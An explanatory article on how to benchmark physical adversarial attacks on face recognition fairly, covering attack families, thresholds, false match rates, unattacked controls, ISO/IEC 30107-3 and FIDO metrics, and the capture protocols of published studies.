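# How to benchmark physical attacks on face recognition fairly

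## How face recognition is attacked in the physical world, and why results are hard to compare

A physical attack on face recognition is an object, pattern or light placed in the scene before a camera takes the picture, so that the recognition system makes a mistake about who is there. For example, specially printed spectacle frames may stop the system from recognising the wearer, or make it mistake them for a particular other person. Security researchers study such attacks because face recognition now unlocks phones, approves payments and controls doors. Privacy researchers study many of the same objects as ways to avoid unwanted surveillance.

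Papers usually sum up an attack with one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the system makes the error the attacker wanted. Each trial compares a reference image with one photograph of one person wearing one attack. The photograph is taken under one condition, which is a fixed combination of pose, expression, lighting, background and camera. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper tends to choose its own people, conditions and rules.

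### From the camera to the decision

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes the usual sequence in face recognition. When an employee stops in front of a camera at an office door, for example, the camera records an image, and a detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth and shifts the face into a standard position. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a recognition model from 2015, from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs from the web.

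Next, a neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person and different for two people. The system compares this embedding with the embedding of a reference image, which it stored when the employee enrolled. A common measure is the cosine similarity, which for two embeddings a and b equals a·b / (|a| |b|). It ranges from -1 to 1, and is higher when the embeddings point in more similar directions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system classifies the two images as showing the same person.

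Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also turns away more employees. Operators can set it by choosing a false match rate, the share of ordinary comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about one stranger in a thousand gets through without any attack.

If the employee first shows a badge at the door, the system only has to compare her face with one reference image for the claimed identity, which is called verification. If she shows nothing, the system has to search everyone on file for a match, which is called identification. To fool verification, an impersonator's score against the target's reference image has to pass the threshold. In identification, that score usually also has to be higher than the impersonator's score against anyone else on file.

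### What the attacker wants and knows

A dodging attack stops the system from matching a person to their own reference image, while an impersonation attack makes it match them to a chosen other person, the victim. Impersonation is generally harder because the embedding has to move towards a particular target rather than just away from its original position. A 60% success rate for impersonation may therefore be a more serious finding than 90% for dodging.

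The literature does not use these terms consistently. Kilany and Mahfouz write "obfuscation" for dodging. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe dodging in one place as the system recognising nobody, and in another as a match to any identity except the right one. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) equates it with avoiding detection. These are different events with different consequences. For example, a camera that detects no face has failed at an earlier step than one that detects a face but cannot identify it. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, separate these two failures by reporting the camera's confidence that a face is present alongside the success rate.

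Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model and calculate how each change to a pattern will move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may either send the target system many images and learn from its answers, or design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. The term "black-box" therefore covers attackers who make thousands of queries as well as those who make none.

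Digital attacks alter the image file after capture and can faintly change every pixel, including the background. A physical attacker controls only the part of the scene that the object or light covers, but can change that part as strongly as they like. Wang and colleagues write the resulting image as (1 − M)·x + M·p, where x is the ordinary photograph, p is the pattern, and M is a mask equal to 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. This formula describes a composite made on a computer. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), which covers patches in general rather than faces, reports that many evaluations of adversarial patches stop at such composites. A success rate measured on them is a digital result, even if the pattern is shaped like a hat.

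### The families of physical attack

Wang and colleagues sort 40 methods by the material or light that carries the pattern. Accessories are printed or 3D-printed versions of everyday items such as spectacle frames, hats and face masks. Stickers go directly on the skin or another surface near the face, and the attacker can choose their position as well as their pattern. Makeup attacks draw the pattern in eye shadow or other cosmetics, which a makeup artist may have to apply by hand. Infrared attacks light the face with wavelengths that cameras detect but people cannot see, typically from small lamps on a hat or visor. Projected-light attacks cast a visible pattern onto the face, and a related group changes the lighting of the whole face.

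Disguises are the most common attacks in the survey's table, with 13 methods that use stickers, 12 that use accessories and 5 that use makeup. Another 5 methods use infrared or lasers, and 5 use projection or relighting. In biometrics, glasses and projected patches also count as presentation attacks, a wider class that includes printed photographs and replayed videos. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that the standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines this class.

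The attack families depend on the test setting in different ways. Many cameras now have a filter that blocks infrared, so an infrared attack can succeed on one camera and fail on another. A projected pattern competes with the light in the room. Makeup applied by hand varies a little each time. A laboratory can therefore favour one family over another by its choice of camera and room.

### What gets lost between the design and the photograph

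Every printed or projected attack begins as a digital design, becomes physical, and ends as a digital image again. Wang and colleagues call this a "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" process, and the pattern loses information along the way.

Printing an attack pattern loses some of it, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show and its resolution limits the finest detail. The result also depends on the material, since paper and silk hold ink differently. Projectors flicker, which affects how much of the pattern the camera records.

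A flat sticker on a face bends with the skin and turns with the head. The room light changes its colours, and it fills fewer pixels at a greater distance. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) lists further changes made by the camera, namely lens distortion, sensor noise, demosaicing (reconstructing full colour from sensor elements that each record only one colour), white balance and compression. It reports that patterns lose a substantial part of their success after realistic capture if their designers ignored this processing.

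Recognition software shrinks the image of a face before analysing it, which removes fine detail however good the printer and the lens are. The three open models that Leonenkova and colleagues used as substitutes, for example, accept images of only 112 by 112 pixels.

A success rate therefore depends on every part of the chain, and laboratories use very different parts. The printers in Wang and colleagues' survey include a compact photo printer and a home inkjet, and the cameras range from a single-lens reflex to a webcam. Some researchers photograph volunteers in a laboratory and pass the pictures to an open model or a commercial online service. Others present the attack to a finished product, such as a phone's face unlock, where they control neither the camera nor the threshold.

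### Two success rates that do not rank two attacks

Attack success rates are hard to compare when the test conditions differ. In an invented example, one laboratory reports that spectacle frames achieve dodging in 90% of trials, and another reports 60% for a sticker on the cheek. The first laboratory photographed six students who looked straight into the lens under a soft studio lamp, made the frames on a photo printer and set the threshold at 0.40. The second recruited twenty people of various ages, asked them to turn their heads by 20 degrees under ceiling lights, used an office printer and set the threshold at 0.30.

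The thresholds alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose a volunteer wearing an attack scores 0.35 against her own reference image. In the first laboratory, that score is below the threshold, so she has dodged the system. In the second, it counts as a match, so the attack has failed. Impersonation would be harder in the first laboratory, because the attacker needs a score above its higher threshold.

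It is hard to say even which attack benefits from the head angle. A turned head tends to lower the score of an unattacked face as well, which helps anyone who wants to dodge recognition, but it may also hide part of the sticker. The frames may be the stronger attack, but we cannot tell from the two percentages, and no later correction can separate the effect of the design from those of the people, lamp, printer, angle and threshold. Comparing the designs would require testing both attacks on the same people in the same conditions.

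Published figures are also hard to compare. Wei and colleagues tabulate the evaluations of 112 methods for concealing identity, including physical ones. The table gives a 31% success rate both for the spectacle frames that founded this line of research in 2016 and for a sticker attack from 2023. The equal rates don't measure progress over those seven years, because the sticker attack was tested against ArcFace, a model released three years after the frames. Wang and colleagues note that the frames later proved ineffective against state-of-the-art models. Some other entries in the column are upper limits, such as "at most 99%", and some methods report a similarity score or a recognition rate instead of a success rate.

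Rerunning older attacks in a new laboratory makes results easier to compare, but it can mean testing an attack in a form it wasn't designed for. Leonenkova and colleagues displayed patterns on a phone that volunteers held near the mouth, in front of a commercial recognition camera. Three earlier methods reached 24%, 24% and 28%, while two versions of the team's own method reached 48% and 56%. Because all five faced the same camera, this is a better comparison than one assembled from separate papers, but it only compares patterns on phone screens. One of the earlier methods came from a purely digital attack, and another, Adversarial Mask, was designed as a fabric mask that covers much of the lower face. Its 28% on a phone doesn't measure how well the mask itself would have performed, and the test had only five volunteers.

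### A complaint that has lasted since at least 2021

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) observed that experimenters usually ask a volunteer to change pose, which is too hard to control and repeat for a fair comparison. In *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) also identified poor reproducibility as a problem and set out to build a comprehensive testing protocol.

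Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the whole field in 2024, finding no unified evaluation framework and no standardised metrics. Lighting, distance, angle and background varied so much between studies that methods were hard to compare fairly, even when the studies used the same measure of success. They asked for standard test environments, both controlled and realistic, and for public datasets captured in them. They also found no accepted measure of how noticeable an attack is to people.

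The most recent evidence supports this. In July 2026 Wei and colleagues wrote that standardised benchmarks for physical methods were "still lacking", in particular for video from several viewpoints, for combinations of sensors and for checks under varied light that a live person is present. They also noted a lack of studies of how attacks carry over to other systems and other thresholds, and called for reproducible testbeds, shared calibration and common reporting standards. The survey by Kilany and Mahfouz, published in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025, deals mainly with digital attacks, so it is weak evidence on physical testing either way.

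Some of these critics were proposing their own protocols, which gave them a reason to stress the gap, but the mixture of measures in Wei and colleagues' table supports their criticism. The field lacks agreement more than ideas, since new studies keep using new set-ups. Research on physical patches outside face recognition has a similar problem. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies report results for only a few viewpoints or distances and do not show how an attack weakens between them.

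### What a fair benchmark has to fix

A fair benchmark must first specify which error counts as success, and at what threshold. It also needs a control that tests the same person in the same conditions, either without the attack or with a harmless object of the same shape. Without a control, nobody can tell whether the pattern on a pair of glasses caused the error or whether any thick frames would have.

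The same people should then wear every competing attack, with the same poses, expressions, lighting, backgrounds and cameras. These conditions should be varied, because testing only frontal faces in soft light would be repeatable but would reveal little about how the attacks perform in a corridor at night. Some laboratories seek repeatability through recapture, which means photographing a face on a screen or print instead of a live person. A benchmark that allows this has to establish how well the results agree with those from real faces.

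A fair benchmark should also give every attacker the same knowledge of the target, the same number of queries and a comparable area of the face to cover. It should either use the same printers and materials for everyone or explicitly treat them as part of the attack.

Finally, the benchmark has to specify how many people take part and how to group their results. A hundred photographs of one volunteer are clustered data, and because they resemble one another, they carry far less information than photographs of a hundred volunteers. A single average over all trials can also hide that an attack works on nearly everyone in one condition and almost nobody in another.

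## What counts as a successful attack: scores, thresholds and unattacked controls

Each trial in a physical test ends with a similarity score, and researchers have to turn many such scores into one result. Most of them count successes. Let s_i be the cosine similarity between the photograph in trial i and a reference image, which shows the wearer in a dodging test and the victim in an impersonation test. With N trials and a threshold t, the attack success rate (ASR) is:

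- Dodging: ASR(t) = (number of trials with s_i ≤ t) / N
- Impersonation: ASR(t) = (number of trials with s_i > t) / N

The main alternative is the mean cosine similarity, (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N, which needs no threshold. A successful dodging attack gives a low mean, and a successful impersonation attack gives a high one.

The survey by Wang and colleagues cites 28 papers that report a success rate, four that report the recognition rate (one minus the success rate) and ten that report cosine similarity, with some overlap. For dodging, the survey's similarity formula compares the attacked picture with the original picture instead of a separate reference image. This tends to make the attack look weaker. Two ordinary photographs of the same person usually score below 1, but an unaltered picture scores exactly 1 against itself, so the attack has to lower the score further. A benchmark should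 use a separate reference image, as real systems do.

### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose a laboratory photographs a volunteer ten times in a patterned hat and ten times with a patterned sticker, and compares each photograph with her own reference image. The invented scores are:

- Hat: 0.31, 0.32, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.36, 0.37
- Sticker: 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.29, 0.38, 0.42, 0.46, 0.51, 0.56

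| Threshold | Dodging success, hat | Dodging success, sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 80% |

The photographs are the same in every row, but the hat goes from never working to always working. The ranking also reverses between thresholds of 0.30 and 0.40, because the hat's scores are close together and the sticker's are spread out. The mean similarity is 0.34 for both attacks, so it does not show this difference. In an impersonation test, raising the threshold lowers the success rate instead.

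The same thing happens with real photographs. *Ghost Attack* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) used a sheet of glass to reflect one person's face over another's, and evaluated the same 8,482 video frames at two thresholds for each of five recognition models. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 5%, ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the frames as someone other than the attacker, and VGG-Face, a model from 2015, accepted 26.70%. At a false match rate of 1%, these figures fell to 13.67% and 2.84%. The rate for AdaFace, a model from 2022, fell only from 8.35% to 5.52%. The stricter threshold moved VGG-Face from second most vulnerable of the five models to second least vulnerable.

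### Best accuracy or a stated false match rate

Many researchers choose the threshold that classifies the most pairs correctly on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* did this for each of its three models and reported accuracy above 99% on ordinary faces.

The standard LFW test has 3,000 pairs of pictures of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. Because the two groups are equally large,

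accuracy = 1 − (false match rate + false non-match rate) / 2,

where the false non-match rate is the share of ordinary same-person comparisons that the system wrongly rejects. An accuracy of 99% therefore only means that the two error rates add up to 2%. The false match rate could be close to zero, or it could be 2%, in which case one stranger in fifty would get through without any attack. Two models with the same accuracy can also sit at different false match rates, so a comparison of their vulnerability partly measures how strict each threshold happens to be.

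Operators of secure systems usually care more about strangers getting in than about total errors. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tightened the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. LFW is too small to set a threshold at the stricter rate, because 3,000 different-person pairs would produce only 0.3 false matches on average.

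The alternative is to fix the false match rate first and derive the threshold from it. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021), which tested patterns printed on face masks, digitally added various masks to pictures of 1,000 people from a public dataset. It then used the threshold that gave a false match rate of 1%, which was 0.38. This is a better basis for comparison because readers know how strict the system was. The calibration pictures also resembled the test in that the people in them wore masks.

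A stated false match rate still depends on the faces used to measure it. Fitzsimmons and Czajka calibrated their thresholds on three datasets and took their test faces from a fourth, so a nominal 1% may not have been 1% for the people in the test. A benchmark can check this by comparing unattacked photographs of each volunteer with the other volunteers' reference images. It can also report success at several false match rates without taking new photographs.

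### Reporting the similarity itself

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* evaluates PadvFace, a forehead sticker attack, without a threshold. It argues that cosine similarity is a more precise measure because the choice of threshold cannot affect it. Zolfi and colleagues gave much the same reason for using similarity in their digital tests. Similarity scores also record how far an attack lowers the match, which a count of successes omits. At a threshold of 0.45, an attack that lowers a score from 0.91 to 0.42 counts the same as one that lowers it to 0.10.

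But an average similarity score doesn't show whether an attack fooled the system, because that depends on the threshold. In the PadvFace impersonation tests, the average score against the victim rose from 0.09 with a bare face to 0.24 with AdvHat, an earlier sticker attack, and to 0.30 with a version of PadvFace. The paper also lists average scores for each of its ten attackers. At a threshold of 0.30, five of these averages would pass with PadvFace and two with AdvHat. At 0.40, two would pass with PadvFace and none with AdvHat. PadvFace does better at both thresholds, but it looks much less dangerous at the higher one.

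Scores from different models are not on a common scale either. The same paper tested its impersonation stickers, which it had designed on ArcFace, on three other models:

| Model | Bare face | With PadvFace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| MobileFace | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CurriculumFace | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

CosFace had the highest final score but the smallest increase. Its score for two different people without an attack was higher than CurriculumFace's score under attack. Neither the final score nor the increase is enough to tell which model is easiest to fool, because that depends on how each model's scores for different people are distributed when there is no attack.

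Researchers can make scores comparable across models without losing detail by converting each score into a false match rate. For example, if an impersonator scores 0.41 and only one in 2,000 ordinary strangers scores that high, the attack succeeds on any system that tolerates a false match rate of 0.05% or more. Publishing the individual scores and the distribution of strangers' scores would let readers apply whatever threshold they need.

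### Who was matched, and in how many attempts

Even with a fixed threshold, an attack's success rate depends on whether matches to the wrong person count. At a false match rate of 1%, ArcFace accepted 13.46% of the *Ghost Attack* frames as a third person who was neither the attacker nor the face in the reflection. It accepted none as the reflected person. If impersonation means matching a chosen victim, the attack's success rate was 0% rather than 13.67%. Matches to third persons may still matter to a building's owner, but some happen by chance. Searching for an ordinary photograph among 98 uninvolved people at a false match rate of 1% gives about one false match on average.

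The number of attempts also matters. Fitzsimmons and Czajka reported that 81 of their 100 videos contained at least one frame that ArcFace accepted at the 1% setting. Counting videos makes sense for a door that opens at the first match, but it gives each attack about 85 attempts, one per frame. If the frames were independent, an ordinary stranger would have a 57% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99^85). Frames from one video resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, and measuring it requires applying the same rule to videos without an attack.

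Zolfi and colleagues used a stricter rule for their simulated surveillance camera, which counted a person as identified only after recognising them in 7 out of 10 consecutive frames. Their recognition rate also left out frames in which the software found no face. This separates recognition from detection, but it means that hiding from the detector never counts as a success. A benchmark should report the number of frames with no detected face separately.

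### Comparing with a bare face and a harmless object

A bare-face control shows how often the system fails without an attack. A control object with a plain or random pattern shows how much of the effect comes from covering part of the face.

Zolfi and colleagues used both. They asked 30 volunteers to walk along a corridor seven times, once for each of the following:

| What the volunteer wore | Frames with correct recognition |
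|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Mask with a printed male face | 30.85% |
| Mask with a printed female face | 28.36% |
| Attack pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Attack pattern on paper | 4.61% |

Without the controls, the fabric mask's dodging success rate would be reported as 94%. But the system also failed on 25% of frames with no mask, 47% with a plain mask, and 69% with a mask printed with an ordinary man's face. The optimised pattern accounts for the remaining 25 percentage points. This breakdown is approximate because the effects may not add up, but most of the failures would have occurred with an ordinary printed face.

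The attack still made a large practical difference. Under the rule of 7 frames in 10, the fabric mask concealed 29 of the 30 volunteers, while no control mask concealed more than 5. The printed faces caused many failures on single frames, but rarely enough in a row to meet the rule.

A control can also show that a test could not measure the attack. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested whether their reflections got past three liveness detectors, which are meant to tell a real face from a picture or mask. One detector accepted 96.27% of the frames with strong reflections as live, but it also accepted 94.25% of those with no reflection. The other two accepted fewer frames with the reflection than without. All the faces were pictures on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject even without a reflection, so the high acceptance rates are weak evidence of what the reflection added.

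The control has to match the condition being tested, because even a change of expression can affect the score of a bare face. In the PadvFace tests, one volunteer scored 0.83 against his or her own reference image with a neutral expression and 0.66 with a sad one. With the full version of the sticker, the same volunteer scored 0.38 and 0.18. The sad expression lowered the score by 0.17 without the sticker and 0.20 with it, so expression could account for most of the difference between the two sticker scores. These tests compared the sticker with a bare forehead, so they cannot separate the effect of the printed pattern from the effect of covering the skin.

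### Counting only people who were recognised before

Some researchers correct for existing failures by leaving them out. The dodging success rate then becomes

(trials where the system recognises the bare face but not the attacked face) / (trials where it recognises the bare face).

For impersonation, the equivalent is to count only trials in which the bare-faced attacker did not already match the victim.

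Suppose a system recognises 80 of 100 bare faces in dim light, but only 30 of the same 100 people when they wear patterned glasses. The raw dodging rate is 70%. If all 30 were among the original 80, the glasses changed the result for 50 of those 80, or 62.5%. Now suppose the system recognises 60 of the original 80 in plain glasses, including the same 30. Then 20 of the 50 failures would have happened with plain glasses too.

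This way of counting removes the people and conditions that are hardest to recognise. It excludes more trials for a poor model than for a good one, so two models tested on the same photographs end up with success rates for different groups of people. Reporting the raw rate, the control rate and the number of excluded trials together avoids most of this problem.

### A case where dodging rises and impersonation falls

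The tables in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* show how much a missing control can matter. This 2022 paper introduced an attack called Face3DAdv and compared it with older ones on rendered three-dimensional faces. One older attack is the momentum iterative method (MIM), which improves a pattern in small steps and carries part of each step into the next. The researchers used ArcFace to make MIM patterns for glasses, then tested them on CosFace, a 2018 model, with faces from LFW.

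| What varied | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| Head tilted up or down | 65.19% | 8.97% |
| Head turned left or right | 60.23% | 11.10% |
| Direction of light | 69.81% | 11.33% |
| All three together | 85.10% | 3.05% |

When pose and light vary together, the attack seems to get stronger if judged by dodging alone, but to lose about two thirds of its strength or more if judged by impersonation. It would be odd for a harder setting to help the pattern in one task and harm it in the other.

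Pose and light probably prevent some matches on their own. A face that is turned, tilted and lit from the side resembles its reference image less, so its score may fall below the threshold whatever the glasses look like. That failed match would appear in the dodging column as a successful attack. The same changes would make impersonation harder, because they would distort the pattern on the glasses and make the attacker less likely to match the victim.

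Other rows of the tables fit this explanation. For MIM patterns made on CosFace and tested on ArcFace, dodging success was 27% to 45% for single variations and 68% for the mixture, while impersonation success fell from 10–13% to 5%. EOT, an attack that optimises a pattern over many random transformations, also did better at dodging and worse at impersonation in the mixture. The same shift in patterns made by different methods suggests that the conditions caused it.

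It does not show how much that cause contributes, though. The paper counts a dodging success only if the model matched the pair before the attack, but that match used the original photograph. We don't know whether CosFace would have recognised the same bare face after it was turned and relit, and the paper gives no failure rate for unattacked faces in each condition.

The missing control is to render the same views without glasses, and again with plain glasses, and count how often CosFace fails to match each face to its reference image. If it failed on 40% of bare faces in the mixture and 5% with single variations, the conditions would probably explain most of the rise in dodging. If it failed on 5% in both, the rise would have to come from the combination of the pattern and the conditions. Until someone runs this control, we can't tell how much of the 85% failure rate is due to the attack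 and how much to the rest of the scene.

### How formal spoofing tests define success

Face recognition vendors can have their products tested for resistance to presentation attacks, the wider class described earlier. The international standard for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition (ISO, 2023) distinguishes impostors from concealers, who correspond to impersonators and dodgers. In verification, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attempts that the full system accepts, and the concealer attack presentation reject rate is the share of concealer attempts that it rejects. Identification has separate rates, which depend on which names the system returns.

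These rates cover the whole system, including any spoof detector. An impostor therefore has to pass both the detector and the face comparison, while a concealer can succeed by failing either. This definition of concealer success suits someone being forced to unlock a phone who wants it to stay locked. It would be a poor definition for someone avoiding surveillance, who gains little if the attack sets off an alarm.

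The standard also defines a rate for the detector alone, which is the share of attacks it classifies as genuine. This rate can be far higher than the IAPAR, because a picture may look live without resembling the victim. NIST's evaluation of presentation attack detection, which published its first results in 2023, measures how many attacks detection software misses at a fixed rate of false alarms on genuine users. Because it leaves out the face comparison, its figures are not attack success rates in the sense used here.

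ISO calls a class of attack objects made by the same method an attack instrument species, and requires testers to rate each species separately. In its example, two systems each face ten species. The first detects 90% of all attacks but misses every attack from one species, while the second detects 85% of the attacks from each species. The first has the better average but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers which species it misses can use that species every time.

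The 2023 edition added a combined measure of security and convenience, which is the IAPAR plus the share of genuine users whom the system rejects at the same threshold. A system that rejected everyone would have a perfect IAPAR of 0% but a combined rate of 100%. Dodging tests need a similar safeguard, because every dodging attack would appear to succeed against such a system.

Results depend on the tester's skill, and ISO warns in the standard that error rates may not be comparable between similar tests or reproducible in another laboratory. A success rate above zero proves that an instrument can work, but a more experienced tester might achieve a higher rate.

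The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, turns such measures into pass marks. Its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1 of its requirements as active. Under *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a laboratory testing face verification for remote identity checks must run the attack tests with 15 people and 14 species, six from level A and eight from the more demanding level B. The IAPAR may not exceed 7% for any species or 4% across all of them.

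The same document requires the vendor to fix one threshold and use it for both strangers and genuine users. At the higher of two certification levels, the laboratory measures ordinary errors on 100 people, and the system may accept at most 0.033% of strangers. It may reject at most 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on whether the reference image is an electronic copy or a photograph of an identity document. If the system never obtains a usable picture of a genuine user, the attempt counts as a rejection. The FIDO Alliance also notes that the rate for strangers does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack, because strangers make no effort to be mistaken for someone else.

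Certified results list these figures together. For example, FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives one product from iProov a false accept rate of 0.021%, a false reject rate of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%, measured under the previous version of the requirements. The low false reject rate shows that the product did not stop attacks by rejecting genuine users.

Research benchmarks could adopt FIDO's fixed threshold, its separate results for each kind of object and its reporting of ordinary errors. The pass marks are less useful to them because FIDO tests whether one product withstands a range of attacks, while a research benchmark compares the strength of different attacks. Two attacks can both stay under 7% and still differ greatly. FIDO's limits also apply only to impostors, so a product can pass without any test of how easily its users can avoid being recognised.

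## Tests on real people: holding pose, expression and light constant

A matching control requires the same pose, expression and light in both photographs, and researchers have handled this in very different ways. In the 2016 test of spectacle frames, three members of the research team moved their heads slightly in front of a camera. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) tested a second design from the same group with larger head movements and several light levels. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) photographed people wearing a hat with a paper sticker on it. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) filmed people walking towards a camera with a grey patch on their forehead. The table adds four studies introduced in earlier sections.

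| Study | People | Head angles | Light | Camera | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacle frames, 2016 | 3 | Slight movement, no degrees | One room, no outside windows | Canon T4i | 30–50 per session, five sessions each |
| Spectacle frames, Sharif and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | On average 13° up-down, 17° left-right, 4° tilt | 5 levels, about 110–850 lux | Canon T4i | Per attack, about 75 for pose and 40 for light |
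| Hat sticker, Komkov and Petiushko, 2019 | 10, of whom 4 in varied conditions | 8 tilts and turns, no degrees | 3 conditions | Not reported | 128 |
| Face mask, Zolfi and colleagues, 2021 | 30 | Walking, angles not reported | Not reported | Dahua network camera | Seven walks each, frames not reported |
| PadvFace sticker, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, 2021 | 10 | Camera moved ±5° sideways, ±2° vertically | 3 levels, no lux | iPhone 12 | 5,880 |
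| Forehead patch, Kaznacheev and colleagues, 2025 | 10 | Natural movement within 15° | Indoor light and daylight | Not reported | 60-second videos, frames not reported |
| Phone screen, Leonenkova and colleagues, 2026 | 5 | Not reported | Not reported | Commercial camera, no model named | 125 trials per method |
| Face paint, *Adversarial Camouflage*, 2026 | 20 | Frontal, both profiles, chin up, chin down, no degrees | One | Not reported | 1,120 |

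Only three of the eight studies give head angles in degrees, one gives light levels in lux, and four name the camera model, so another laboratory could not closely recreate most of these tests.

The image counts are also hard to compare. Komkov and Petiushko took four photographs of each of ten people and 22 more of each of four of them, 128 in total. Only 54 show the printed attack. The rest are reference images, controls and pictures for fitting the sticker. *Adversarial Camouflage* has 1,120 photographs. Photographing 20 people in five poses, with four patterns and at two distances, gives 800. The other 320 would fit eight people who normally wear glasses and posed a second time with them on. A quarter of the 1,120 photographs show unpainted faces.

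### The PadvFace protocol

The PadvFace researchers controlled the conditions more tightly than the others, and their protocol has two stages. In the first, each of ten people sits still, 50 cm from an iPhone 12, for four videos of three to five seconds. Each video shows a different expression: neutral, happy, sad or mouth open. The researchers use one frame from each video to design the sticker, and the neutral frame is also the person's reference image.

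In the second stage, the person wears the printed 13 by 5.8 cm sticker on the forehead and sits 50 cm from a cross-shaped rail, which moves the camera through 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up and down. The room has no windows, and a ring lamp 50 cm in front of the face provides three levels of light, which the paper calls dark, normal and light.

The researchers film six videos of each person wearing each sticker. Three show a neutral expression, one at each light level, and the other three show the remaining expressions in normal light. The researchers take about 35 frames from each video, or about 210 images per person and sticker. They also film each person under the same six conditions without a sticker, so every condition has its own bare-face control.

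The protocol tests six of the 12 combinations of four expressions and three light levels. It omits a sad expression in dim light, for example. It can therefore show the effect of changing expression or light alone, but not whether changing both has a larger effect than changing either one.

The 5,880 images correspond to 168 videos of 35 frames each. Filming all ten people in all six conditions, both bare-faced and with two versions of the sticker for each task (dodging and impersonation), would have taken 300 videos. Probably only some of the people were filmed in every condition, and the paper's results by expression and light list three people for each task.

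### Moving the camera instead of the head

The researchers used a rail because people find it hard to repeat a pose. In *LFD*, Kim, Khan and colleagues (2026) photographed 115 people to build a face dataset for lensless cameras. They supervised the poses and estimated head angles from webcam pictures. In the straight-ahead pose, the left-right angle averaged 6.6 degrees, with a standard deviation of 8.2 degrees. If the angles followed a normal distribution, about 34% of these pictures would fall within PadvFace's range of ±5 degrees. Correcting for the average offset, which may reflect where the webcam stood, would raise this to 46%.

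These figures include differences between people, differences between pictures of the same person, and errors from the software that estimates the angles, so one volunteer may repeat a pose more closely. But people asked to make one movement can also make others. When people in the dataset turned left, they also tilted their heads by 18 degrees and looked down by 8 degrees on average. When they turned right, the averages were 19 and 11 degrees.

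What people wear can change their pose too. Kim and colleagues' volunteers lowered their heads to reduce glare when they put on sunglasses. If attack spectacles had the same effect, a bare-face control would differ from the attack in pose as well as in the pattern. Plain spectacles of the same shape would be a better control.

A rail makes the same movement for every person and sticker, and the sitter does not have to do anything. This removes most of the variation from turning the neck. The sitter can still drift, and the paper mentions no headrest.

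Turning the head changes both the camera's view of the face and the light on it, while moving the camera around someone who sits still changes only the view. When someone turns under a fixed lamp, the light reaches the face from a new direction, so one cheek darkens and the shadow of the nose moves.

The difference can be large even for small turns. The light a surface receives is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the lamp and the direction the surface faces. If part of a cheek already faces 60 degrees away from the lamp, turning it a further 5 degrees reduces its light by about 15%, and turning it 20 degrees reduces it by about 65%. The rail reproduces neither change. A flat sticker facing the lamp loses only 0.4% of its light in a 5-degree turn, so the rail approximates a turn better for the sticker than for the sides of the face.

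The rail also suits stickers better than attacks that aim light at the lens. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, built an infrared laser into a pair of spectacles and assumed it would point directly at the camera from a stable distance. At 50 cm, a 5-degree movement shifts the camera by about 4.4 cm. That could take it out of the beam, and a rail test would then partly measure how well the wearer aims the laser.

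Such attacks have their own settings to hold constant. In a test with five attackers, an average of only 18 of 190 laser power settings produced dodging. A setting that concealed one person's identity could prevent the system from finding another person's face at all.

### How much expression and light mattered

The table below shows PadvFace's dodging scores for the three people with detailed results. A lower score with the sticker means a stronger attack. The researchers designed this version of the sticker for a neutral face in normal light.

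| Person | What varied | Bare face | With sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04 | Expression | 0.66–0.83 | 0.29–0.50 |
| 04 | Light | 0.81–0.83 | 0.48–0.50 |
| 07 | Expression | 0.91–0.95 | 0.40–0.45 |
| 07 | Light | 0.92–0.96 | 0.38–0.44 |
| 09 | Expression | 0.79–0.93 | 0.47–0.65 |
| 09 | Light | 0.90–0.93 | 0.49–0.56 |

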